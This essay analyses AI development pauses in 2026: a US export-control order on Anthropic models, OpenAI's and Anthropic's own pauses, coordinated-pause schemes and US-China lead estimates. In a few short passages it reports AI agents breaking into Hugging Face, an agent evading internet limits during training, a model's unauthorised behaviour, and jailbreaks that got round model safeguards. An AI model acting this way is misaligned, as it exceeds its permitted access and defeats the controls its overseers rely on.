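The government cited national security but, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out, did not publish the letter. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amazon had found a method that officials believed gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. It also said that the same standard would halt new releases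 by every frontier company, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. The company had an obvious interest in this argument, but if it was right about the other models, the order removed little danger, because anyone with bad intentions could use one of those instead.

The legal basis, export control law, was also unusual. Export controls normally govern the transfer of goods, software and technical knowledge, and the US government uses them to keep advanced chips from China. Someone who uses Fable 5 receives its answers but not its weights. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes extending these laws to the mere use of a model as unprecedented and legally uncertain.

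The department first eased the controls on 26 June by letting selected organisations use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In return, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote, the company had promised to address security risks in the models and work with the government on standards for future ones. *Anthropic Export Controls*, from the small news outlet The AZB, adds that Anthropic had built in a further safeguard and that the department reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

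The restriction also affected OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the administration had approved, but it said this should not become the normal procedure.

### Allies and China

The order treated citizens of allied countries the same as citizens of rival countries. Anthropic already barred users in China, so most of the foreigners who lost access were probably in countries friendly to the United States. Their governments learned that a private letter from the US government could end access to a leading model overnight. This gives them a reason to support domestic AI developers, though they could not have built a substitute in 18 days.

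China had little reason to respond in kind, because the order did not restrain American development. Xinhua, its state news agency, covered the end of the controls in *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), a short factual report without comment from Beijing. The report is not much evidence of what Chinese officials thought. They could reasonably have seen the order as an attempt to keep a powerful technology for Americans, since its terms depended on nationality.

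### The five questions

Italy was not a leader in AI, and its regulator gave up no technological advantage by restricting a foreign product. OpenAI could keep training models throughout the block. The United States was the leader, but its order interrupted the use of two finished models and left Anthropic free to train new ones. The order came closest to restricting development by cutting off access for the company's foreign employees, who might have used the models in research.

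The restrictions hurt users and companies more than the governments that imposed them. Italian users lost official access to a service that many could still reach, and OpenAI lost a small market for a month. Anthropic lost sales of its newest models while it was preparing to offer shares to the public. Neither government gave up enough to show a rival that it would accept real sacrifices for safety.

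The two restrictions differed most in transparency. The Garante published its conditions, so other regulators could study them and OpenAI knew what it had to do. The Commerce Department kept its letter private, so foreign governments could see that the models were unavailable but not what standard a model had to meet, and they could not have adopted that standard themselves.

Users could easily replace the lost service in both cases. Italians used VPNs or Copilot, and Anthropic's customers could turn to its older models or to a competitor. This leakage in the use of AI doesn't show how much leakage a ban on development would cause, because a company trying to replace a halted frontier developer would need chips, staff and many months.

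Other regulators then began working jointly with Italy but did not copy its block. Italy lifted the block once OpenAI had made its changes, which outlasted it. A single regulator could start this process because Europe already had a common law and a board where its authorities met, and because OpenAI wanted to stay in the European market. The United States and China share no AI law or regulator, and the leading American companies do not depend on Chinese customers.

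## AI companies that paused on their own

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly stopped or delayed their own work, including training, although no law required it. The Italian and American orders did not stop anyone from training new models. Anthropic had once promised to halt training whenever its safety measures fell short, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

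Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The policy's central commitment was never to train an AI system unless the company could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. This commitment did not depend on rivals' agreement, so Anthropic would have to halt on its own if its safety work fell behind.

*Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the company dropped this commitment. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training alone while competitors continued. Anthropic denied giving in to market pressure and said that politics and competition had changed. Its new policy promises openness and safety efforts that match those of rivals. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company would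 no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

If AI developers promise only to match their rivals' caution, none of them will pause first, and the least careful one sets the standard for all. Anthropic's earlier promise also had a weakness, because nobody could know whether the company would keep it once doing so became expensive.

In a 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked all laboratories to pause for six months (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, because it thought pausing alone would do little except change which developer was in the lead. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* notes that the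 proposal was short on specifics. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept" because one of the rivals will always refuse.

In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley gave rough numbers for the case against stopping alone. In his example, AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60 percent chance if a rival does. The chance is therefore 60 percent if Anthropic leaves the race, and about 67 percent if it stays with a one-in-three chance of winning.

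Staying then looks better by almost seven points, as long as Anthropic's presence doesn't speed up other developers. Amodei admits in his November essay that a leading company also accelerates the field. If that acceleration lowers the odds by more than the advantage of staying, Anthropic should leave. Nobody has measured the effect, and the 80 and 60 percent figures are guesses that assume Anthropic is the safer builder.

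### What stopped in 2026

The two companies held back models or training at least six times during the year.

| When | Company | What stopped | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Release of Mythos | About four months | Its ability to exploit software flaws |
| July and August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Its agents broke into Hugging Face |
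| From late September | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | Until it had more safeguards | An agent got around limits on internet access |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Unauthorised behaviour |
| November to January | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks | Security and alignment |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it detects misuse better | Misuse |

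OpenAI's pauses followed accidents. After the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) on the models it was preparing for release. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that this pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. A few days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model.

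OpenAI paused training in September because an agent had bypassed a filter during training and consulted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company set a condition for resuming but no date. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the pause had a "real competitive cost" and complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards.

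KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. The model had done worse in safety tests, according to the Wall Street Journal, cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). OpenAI gave up a finished product, but Astra itself remained on sale.

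### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text from an enormous amount of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well it follows human intentions and values. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

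*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that dozens of Anthropic's technical staff had already moved to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following, including several senior leaders. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computers and has dealt with more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses. Moving staff probably matters more than the dates of the pause, because staff now working on safety will not be speeding up the next model when training resumes.

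Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, Anthropic would give up about 12 to 23 percent of its lead over China if Chinese developers kept up their pace. In September Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Six weeks is only 6 to 12 percent of the extra year or two for safety research that he thought would now greatly reduce the risk.

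WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a company could stop completely for six weeks and still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it had the year before. Anthropic did not stop completely. Amodei acknowledged that smaller research runs continued and would make up for part of the delay.

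Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one group of models and would spend the time refining them anyway. Someone replied that an employee would expose such a public lie. The papers Anthropic filed for its stock market listing on 26 October are better evidence. They already mentioned a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement there would carry legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone something.

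Investors did not treat the delay as a disaster, and Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the essay. Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the stock that day, and the filing had already disclosed the delay, so the rise does not show that the market thought waiting was good for business. Still, the rise makes the delay weaker evidence of sacrifice than Amodei suggests.

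### Whether rivals slowed down

Google kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an unfriendly account of Amodei's essay, counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

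Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had welcomed Amodei's September essay. Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, said that people must not hand society over to AI. Neither man committed his company to stopping any work. Chinese developers had less reason to respond to an American company's delay, since they were behind and it gave them a chance to catch up, although it is unclear how fast they can advance without American models to learn from. News reports of Anthropic's delay named no rival that had followed it, but they appeared within a day or so, too early for much of a response.

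On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could monitor AI behaviour better. Sam Altman backed the idea, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, responded with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes their view that shared standards would keep more cautious developers from being disadvantaged.

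Pachocki wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. OpenAI reports its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. On a sample of OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A score of 0.91 is equivalent to choosing among about 2.5 equally likely tokens. Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, equivalent to choosing among about two, but says he does not know what they will be.

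Perplexity is hard to compare across companies because it depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. If two models each have a total uncertainty of 90 about the same text, one that splits it into 100 tokens averages 0.90 per token, while one that splits it into 125 averages 0.72. The second appears much closer to a limit although it predicts the text no better. Measuring uncertainty per character would remove this problem, but training after pretraining can also make a model more capable without changing its score. Pachocki therefore wants to combine perplexity with other tests.

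### What spread more easily

Support for having the means to slow down spread quickly among AI company employees in July. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* gives an early count, by company, of signatures on the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", with staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
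| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The shares understate the letter's support among company leaders. Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Few if any signatures came from xAI. According to Axios, Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording, so OpenAI staff who signed were not really defying the company. The letter was also easy to sign because it didn't ask the companies to give up anything.

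In September Anthropic promised to host embedded evaluators, and within days Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic has since let METR review internal data and interview staff, which METR used to estimate the company's speed. But Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly to protect their trade secrets.

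Government support followed on 29 September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes promises of internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Amodei's November proposals go further, because he wants mandatory testing and rules for models that companies use only internally.

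The promise to admit evaluators was easier to match than a halt because a company that admits them can keep training and selling. It loses little if its rivals refuse, and it may gain something, such as a better reputation with recruits and officials. A company that halts alone falls further behind the longer its rivals continue. The promise was also vague enough that two companies could make it and then allow different amounts of access. It would be harder for them to disagree about whether a model is in training.

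Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that voluntary evaluators can restrain their hosts. Banks admit supervisors because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator at Anthropic would work beside people who earn far more, would have the skills to do their jobs, and might soon apply for one. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. METR's estimate is some evidence against him because it was awkward for a company calling for a slower pace. However, investors may have liked it.

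Evaluators could still make a later halt easier if they could see a company's training schedule and chip use, because they could then tell competitors whether a promised pause had begun. OpenAI complained in November that it lacked this kind of information about its rivals.

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for an American law. Companies would have to assess risks before they train a model or use it internally, submit to tests by government agencies or licensed bodies, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement, and slow frontier development as a whole. To slow development, Amodei would rather block models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards than limit the computing power companies devote to progress.

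To limit AI self-improvement, Amodei suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. An agency could extend the wait, which he compares to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, during which a new frontier model may do safety work but not research meant to make later models more capable.

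Suppose a company needs 120 days to build each model and cannot start until it may use the previous one. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 12 percent, and a 90-day wait by 75 percent. If automation cuts the work to 30 days, the same waits lengthen the cycle by 47 and 300 percent. The rule therefore has its greatest effect when AI is accelerating its own development. The real delay would be shorter because researchers could use the older model in the meantime. A company could also describe capability research as safety work, and Anthropic itself decides how to classify its research.

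### A scheme for pausing together

In 2023 two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) designed a way to avoid the disadvantage of stopping alone. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, propose five steps:

1. Developers or outside experts test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it, along with similar models.
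3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too.
4. Researchers investigate the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

During the pause, developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use and hold back related research. They could not restrict access to models whose weights they had published, so Alaga and Schuett propose that participants not publish the weights of frontier models.

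Under this scheme, a developer that reports a danger falls less far behind its competitors, because they have to stop too. OpenAI paused on its own after the Hugging Face break-in, but the scheme could have required Anthropic and Google to pause similar models as well. The prospect of a forced pause gives competitors a reason to demand a very high threshold for failure and to argue that their own models are different. Alaga and Schuett leave both the threshold and the meaning of "similar" open. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that a laboratory should pause if it detects sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but it is easier to agree on that principle than to agree that a particular model should be paused.

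American competition law is another obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they treat some kinds as illegal without considering the reasons for them. Agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example, and Felstead warns that a court could see a joint pause as one. The risk depends on the version of the scheme:

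| Version | Legal risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers agree to pause together | High |
| Each developer has a contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses | Lower than for a direct agreement, but substantial |
| A law requires developers to pause | Low, because they are obeying the law |

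The features that would make a pause work, such as a firm commitment and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. Arguing that the pause was needed for safety might not be a successful defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public, calling the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient with AI because a catastrophe would harm people who never bought the product. But a company that lost could have to pay three times the damage, and the prospect of years in court may be enough to deter companies from agreeing to pause.

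Nobody has tested a joint AI pause in court, and Pachocki's common limits would face the same legal uncertainty if developers formally agreed to them. The safest course for companies is to persuade Congress to require a joint pause, as Amodei now hopes to do. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors. The inquiry could at least clarify what companies may do without a new law.

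### The charge of self-interest

Karpf believes that Amodei's fears are sincere but come second to his commercial ambitions. Amodei's proposals would require rivals to adopt testing that Anthropic already does, and he was not worried enough to delay a stock market listing that raised $81 billion. David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to hold back competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, argues that only firms with large legal teams could comply with such rules. He also objects that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who would enforce them.

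Anthropic rejects the accusation of capture. The economist Alex Tabarrok, cited by UA.News, replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas the AI debate is happening in public before people who distrust the industry. His argument is only partly convincing, because lobbying over the details is less public. In October someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and one of the company's lobbyists promised changes, including on whether the bill would override state laws. In a November essay, Amodei wrote that states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas.

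The threshold rule he favours would bind the most capable models first, so it would restrain Anthropic before a weaker competitor. A leader can still gain from such a rule if its competitors must stop at the same threshold, just as the United States kept its advantage when everyone stopped testing nuclear weapons. DuPont also had a commercial interest in the Montreal Protocol, which still helped the ozone layer. Anthropic's motives matter most for the promises that nobody else can enforce, such as the 14-day wait.

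Other critics think Anthropic is doing far too little. Shortly before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its offices and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Zvi would like Amodei to say whether he would want a full pause if every relevant country and company joined. Such a pause would remove Amodei's worry about authoritarian states, but not his other reasons for rejecting one, which are that AI has great benefits and can be built safely. Zvi finds no explanation of why Amodei is confident about safety, or of how Anthropic would recognise that it was wrong.

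### The five questions

Anthropic and OpenAI were among the leaders, but neither was far ahead. A company with a three-month lead can pause for six weeks and still be ahead, but it would fall well behind if it paused for a year. This may be why the companies paused for weeks at a time.

Outsiders cannot calculate how much the companies lost by pausing. Amodei wrote in October that holding back Mythos had probably used up a significant part of a several-month lead. OpenAI gave up a model it had been about to sell. Both companies sacrificed more by pausing than by signing the White House accord, but they continued to earn money from their other models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and updated both Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

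Customers could tell when a company withheld a model, but not when it held off on starting a training run. METR's access to Anthropic is the closest thing to an inspection so far.

Competitors could replace some of the lost activity. A customer who wanted a newer model in November could turn to Google. Nobody has measured how much business moved, or whether Google trained anything sooner because Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped. Google had its own reasons to release the Gemini 4 models, so their release alone is not evidence of leakage.

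OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators, but no company is known to have stopped training because another had stopped. OpenAI paused because its own agents had misbehaved, and Anthropic said it was holding itself to a higher standard. In early December, Anthropic's delay was set to last at least a few more weeks, and only Anthropic could decide when to end it.

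## If the United States slowed alone: what China would do

Anthropic could delay a model by six weeks and still expect to be near the front, but if a US law slowed every American developer, China could carry on and take the lead. How likely that is depends on what the Chinese government would do and how fast Chinese developers could progress without American models to learn from. Most published estimates concern that speed.

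### Proposals and their status

The Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence is the most sweeping proposal. Milder ones would limit the computing power companies may use, restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, or delay the release of new models. By early December 2026, none of these proposals was federal law. President Trump had rejected a slowdown, the White House accord was voluntary, and Anthropic's lobbyists were still promising changes to their draft bill. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, American regulation seems to be heading towards longer safety testing before release.

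Most people who favor a pause want a mutual one, as Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out. The blog post mtslive's *America First* is more open to the United States slowing alone. It argues that if Chinese developers mainly copy American models, slowing those models might slow AI development worldwide without a treaty, though it describes this as speculation.

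In December 2026 ChinaTalk tried to quantify the effect of the United States slowing alone. It considered a law that limits what American companies may use to build models, and a scenario in which companies build at full speed but hold each model back for longer. It concluded that the United States could probably do either and stay ahead of China. The numbers come mostly from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington.

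### How far behind China is

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index and compares the dates when American and Chinese models reached similar scores. Since 2023, every leading model on the index has been American, and Epoch finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

The average over three years is more reliable than any single comparison, which is rough. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3 in September 2025, slightly below the 146.8 of OpenAI's o3, which had come out in April. But Epoch's uncertainty range for Qwen3-Max is about 140 to 153. The low end would put it below a small OpenAI model from January, and the high end would put it above GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model.

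Other estimates from 2026 are mostly close to Epoch's. After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the Council on Foreign Relations put the gap at six to eight months. Britain's AI Security Institute found that China's leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

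Stanford University's annual AI report seems to contradict this. MeriTalk's *US-China AI Model Gap Narrows as US Leads in Data Centers* quotes its finding that the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026. But a 2.7 percent lead in scores can still mean a lead of several months if the best models gain only a few points in half a year. By late 2026 the scores had also moved apart on another index, where the leading American model had 65 points and the leading Chinese one 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Part of that difference comes from a change in how the index works.

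Epoch uses release dates, which may understate how far China is behind. American companies sometimes keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds its own guess of two months to the gap to account for this.

All these figures describe the past. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes between how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level and how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. A decision to slow down depends on the second, which could be much longer if the follower has been getting help from the leader.

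### What computing power predicts

According to ChinaTalk, IFP estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. IFP calculates that this advantage alone should put China about 13 months behind, based on how capabilities have grown with computing power.

Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that gave the United States 74 percent of the world's high-end computing power for AI and China 14 percent, a ratio of only 5.3. That ratio isn't directly comparable with the 16-fold figure, because it compares countries rather than what leading laboratories can use. Still, if a 16-fold advantage gives a 13-month lead on a logarithmic scale, a 5.3-fold advantage gives a lead of about eight months. China would then be almost exactly as far behind as expected from its share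 of computing power, which would leave little for copying to explain.

It is also uncertain how many months of lead an advantage in computing power provides. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years, while IFP's scale would make it about 11 months. *Why America Wins*, an older AI Futures Project article, predicted that five times the computing power would give the United States a lead of only three to six months, partly because each country's chips are divided up.

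### What distillation recovers

If China should be 13 months behind but is only about seven, the main reason, according to IFP, is distillation. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) notes that many companies legitimately use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies that distill a rival's model without permission.

Chinese companies' copying of American AI has grown. Toner (2026) told the Senate that Anthropic had reported that three Chinese companies used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September, Anthropic was attributing over 180 million messages in five months to five Chinese companies, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

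The effect of this copying is harder to establish than its volume. IFP estimates that distillation closes about 6.5 months of the gap that computing power predicts, or half of it. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. That matches IFP's figures, since two doublings at 3.25 months each come to 6.5 months.

IFP based the estimate partly on experiments in which DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of its own R1 model, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that R1 scored 79.8 percent on a mathematics competition, while a smaller model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored 72.6 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. Distillation also appeared to save far more computing power on one mathematics test than on a set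 of science questions, so any estimate of the savings depends heavily on which test is used.

Epoch thinks the evidence from a wider range of tasks weakly suggests a severalfold saving. One of its examples is Olmo 3, an American open model that beat others of its size with a sixth of the training data, though distillation was only part of the method. On IFP's scale, a threefold saving is worth about five months and a sixfold saving about eight. IFP's figure of 6.5 months is reasonable within that range, but nobody has measured it directly.

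Some specialists think distillation gets too much credit. War on the Rocks argues that R1's efficiency came mainly from a change in reinforcement learning, that Moonshot developed its own methods for coordinating many agents, and that ending distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. Toner told the Senate that distillation was far from the only reason Chinese companies could follow so quickly.

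ChinaTalk agrees that there are other reasons but says many of them also depend on the United States. It calls them all "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another. A follower can skip methods the leader has found useless. It can buy training data and practice tasks months later, when they are cheaper, or learn the leader's methods from blog posts, gossip and spies. Sometimes it also learns from the leader what to work on. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a source who said that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be making self-driving cars.

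### Cutting American computing power

The following examples are only illustrations. They use IFP's numbers and assume that every doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time to the lead. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings and corresponds to a 13-month lead, so each doubling is worth 3.25 months. If a law halved American computing power, the advantage would shrink from 16-fold to eightfold, and the lead predicted from computing power would fall by 3.25 months.

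What happens to the actual lead depends on whether distillation always recovers the same number of months or always closes half of the gap.

| American computing power | Advantage over China | Lead from computing power alone | Lead if distillation recovers up to 6.5 months | Lead if distillation closes half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
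| Half | 8 times | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 times | 6.5 months | None | 3.25 months |
| An eighth | 2 times | 3.25 months | None | 1.6 months |

Companies could therefore lose half their computing power and keep at least half their lead. For large cuts, the last column is probably more accurate, because a follower has less to copy as it catches up. Even so, the United States would have very little of its lead left after giving up seven-eighths of its computing power.

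The table assumes a single cut, after which both countries' computing power grows at the same rate. A fixed ceiling would reduce the American lead much more. If American computing power stayed at today's level, the United States would lose another 3.25 months of its predicted lead each time China's doubled. The example also leaves out the effect on research. Epoch AI reports that most of the computing power at AI companies goes to experiments, so a cap on only the largest training runs would leave much of the work unaffected. Removing half of all chips would also slow the search for better methods.

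### Holding models back

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, computing power stays the same. Suppose an American company finishes a model in month 0 and releases it immediately, and a Chinese model of the same quality appears in month 7. If the American company instead waits until month 6 to release its model, Chinese developers lose up to six months of access to it. Their own model slips to month 13 if their work depends entirely on that access, but still appears in month 7 if they can manage without it.

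| | Chinese model appears | Lead in models built | Lead in models released |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | Month 7 | 7 months | 7 months |
| Six-month delay, followers need the released model | Month 13 | 13 months | 7 months |
| Six-month delay, followers don't need it | Month 7 | 7 months | 1 month |

ChinaTalk expects an outcome closer to the middle row. In that case, withholding models would leave the American lead on the market about the same and widen the lead inside the laboratories. This assumes that American companies keep building at the same speed, that nobody steals the withheld model, and that customers given early access don't pass on its outputs.

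Followers would keep learning from older models, so they would probably lose less than the full six months. ChinaTalk also acknowledges that this scenario isn't pacing, since capabilities grow as fast as before. Withholding a model may give testers time to find a flaw before the public gets it, but would not prevent accidents during training, like the break-in at Hugging Face. A company could also use the withheld model to build the next one.

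### If American companies stop the copying

American companies are already trying to end distillation by hiding most of their models' reasoning and looking for suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says its testers now recover hidden reasoning less than 1 percent of the time, down from 54 percent. The measures could reduce Anthropic's revenue by 5 to 7 percent, according to Hindustan Times, which makes them better evidence of its commitment than a press statement. But these are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the defences.

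Chinese labs could try several ways around limits on copying American models. ChinaTalk describes a grey market that resells access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and researchers have trained models to reconstruct hidden reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary. Programming skills, which an AI needs to help build its successor, are especially hard to protect because the customer has to see the code the model writes and the commands it runs. About 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's earlier report came from one company, MiniMax, which was mainly after programming skills.

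If the defences work, China would fall further behind, perhaps to the 13 months expected from its computing power, which would give the United States more room to slow down. But China would also no longer depend on American releases, so holding a model back would not delay the Chinese equivalent. Adding the full benefit of the defences to the full benefit of the delay would be double-counting, because both work by taking away the help China gets from American releases.

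Safeguards against distillation have already begun to test how much Chinese companies depend on it. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, missed the November date for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because those safeguards had improved, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. A new American rule on renting chips could push the model into 2027. Moonshot expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all the computing power it rents abroad.

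Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on distillation and limits on renting chips affect different stages of training (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). Distillation helps mostly with refining an existing model, so losing it delays the next update. Pretraining needs a lot of chips, so limits on renting them would delay the next flagship.

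The sources at the companies are anonymous, and a company whose model is late may want to blame Washington. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month. Still, the delays are better evidence of dependence than the experiments with R1. They show what happens when followers lose access to American models and chips while the Americans keep developing AI, but an American slowdown would test more than that.

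### Saving the lead for later

Amodei thinks a country can slow down only by as much as it is ahead. If it slows by more, he writes, unrestrained Chinese projects will overtake it. He therefore wants the largest possible lead, to give democracies "the breathing room we need in order to pace effectively". Anthropic believes that tighter chip controls and an end to distillation could make the lead 12 to 24 months.

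One argument for waiting is that a month of delay may be worth more in a few years, when models are more dangerous and researchers can learn more from studying them. On the figures above, a country that halves its computing power now would have only three to five months of lead left by then, which would not cover a six-month pause if it needed one.

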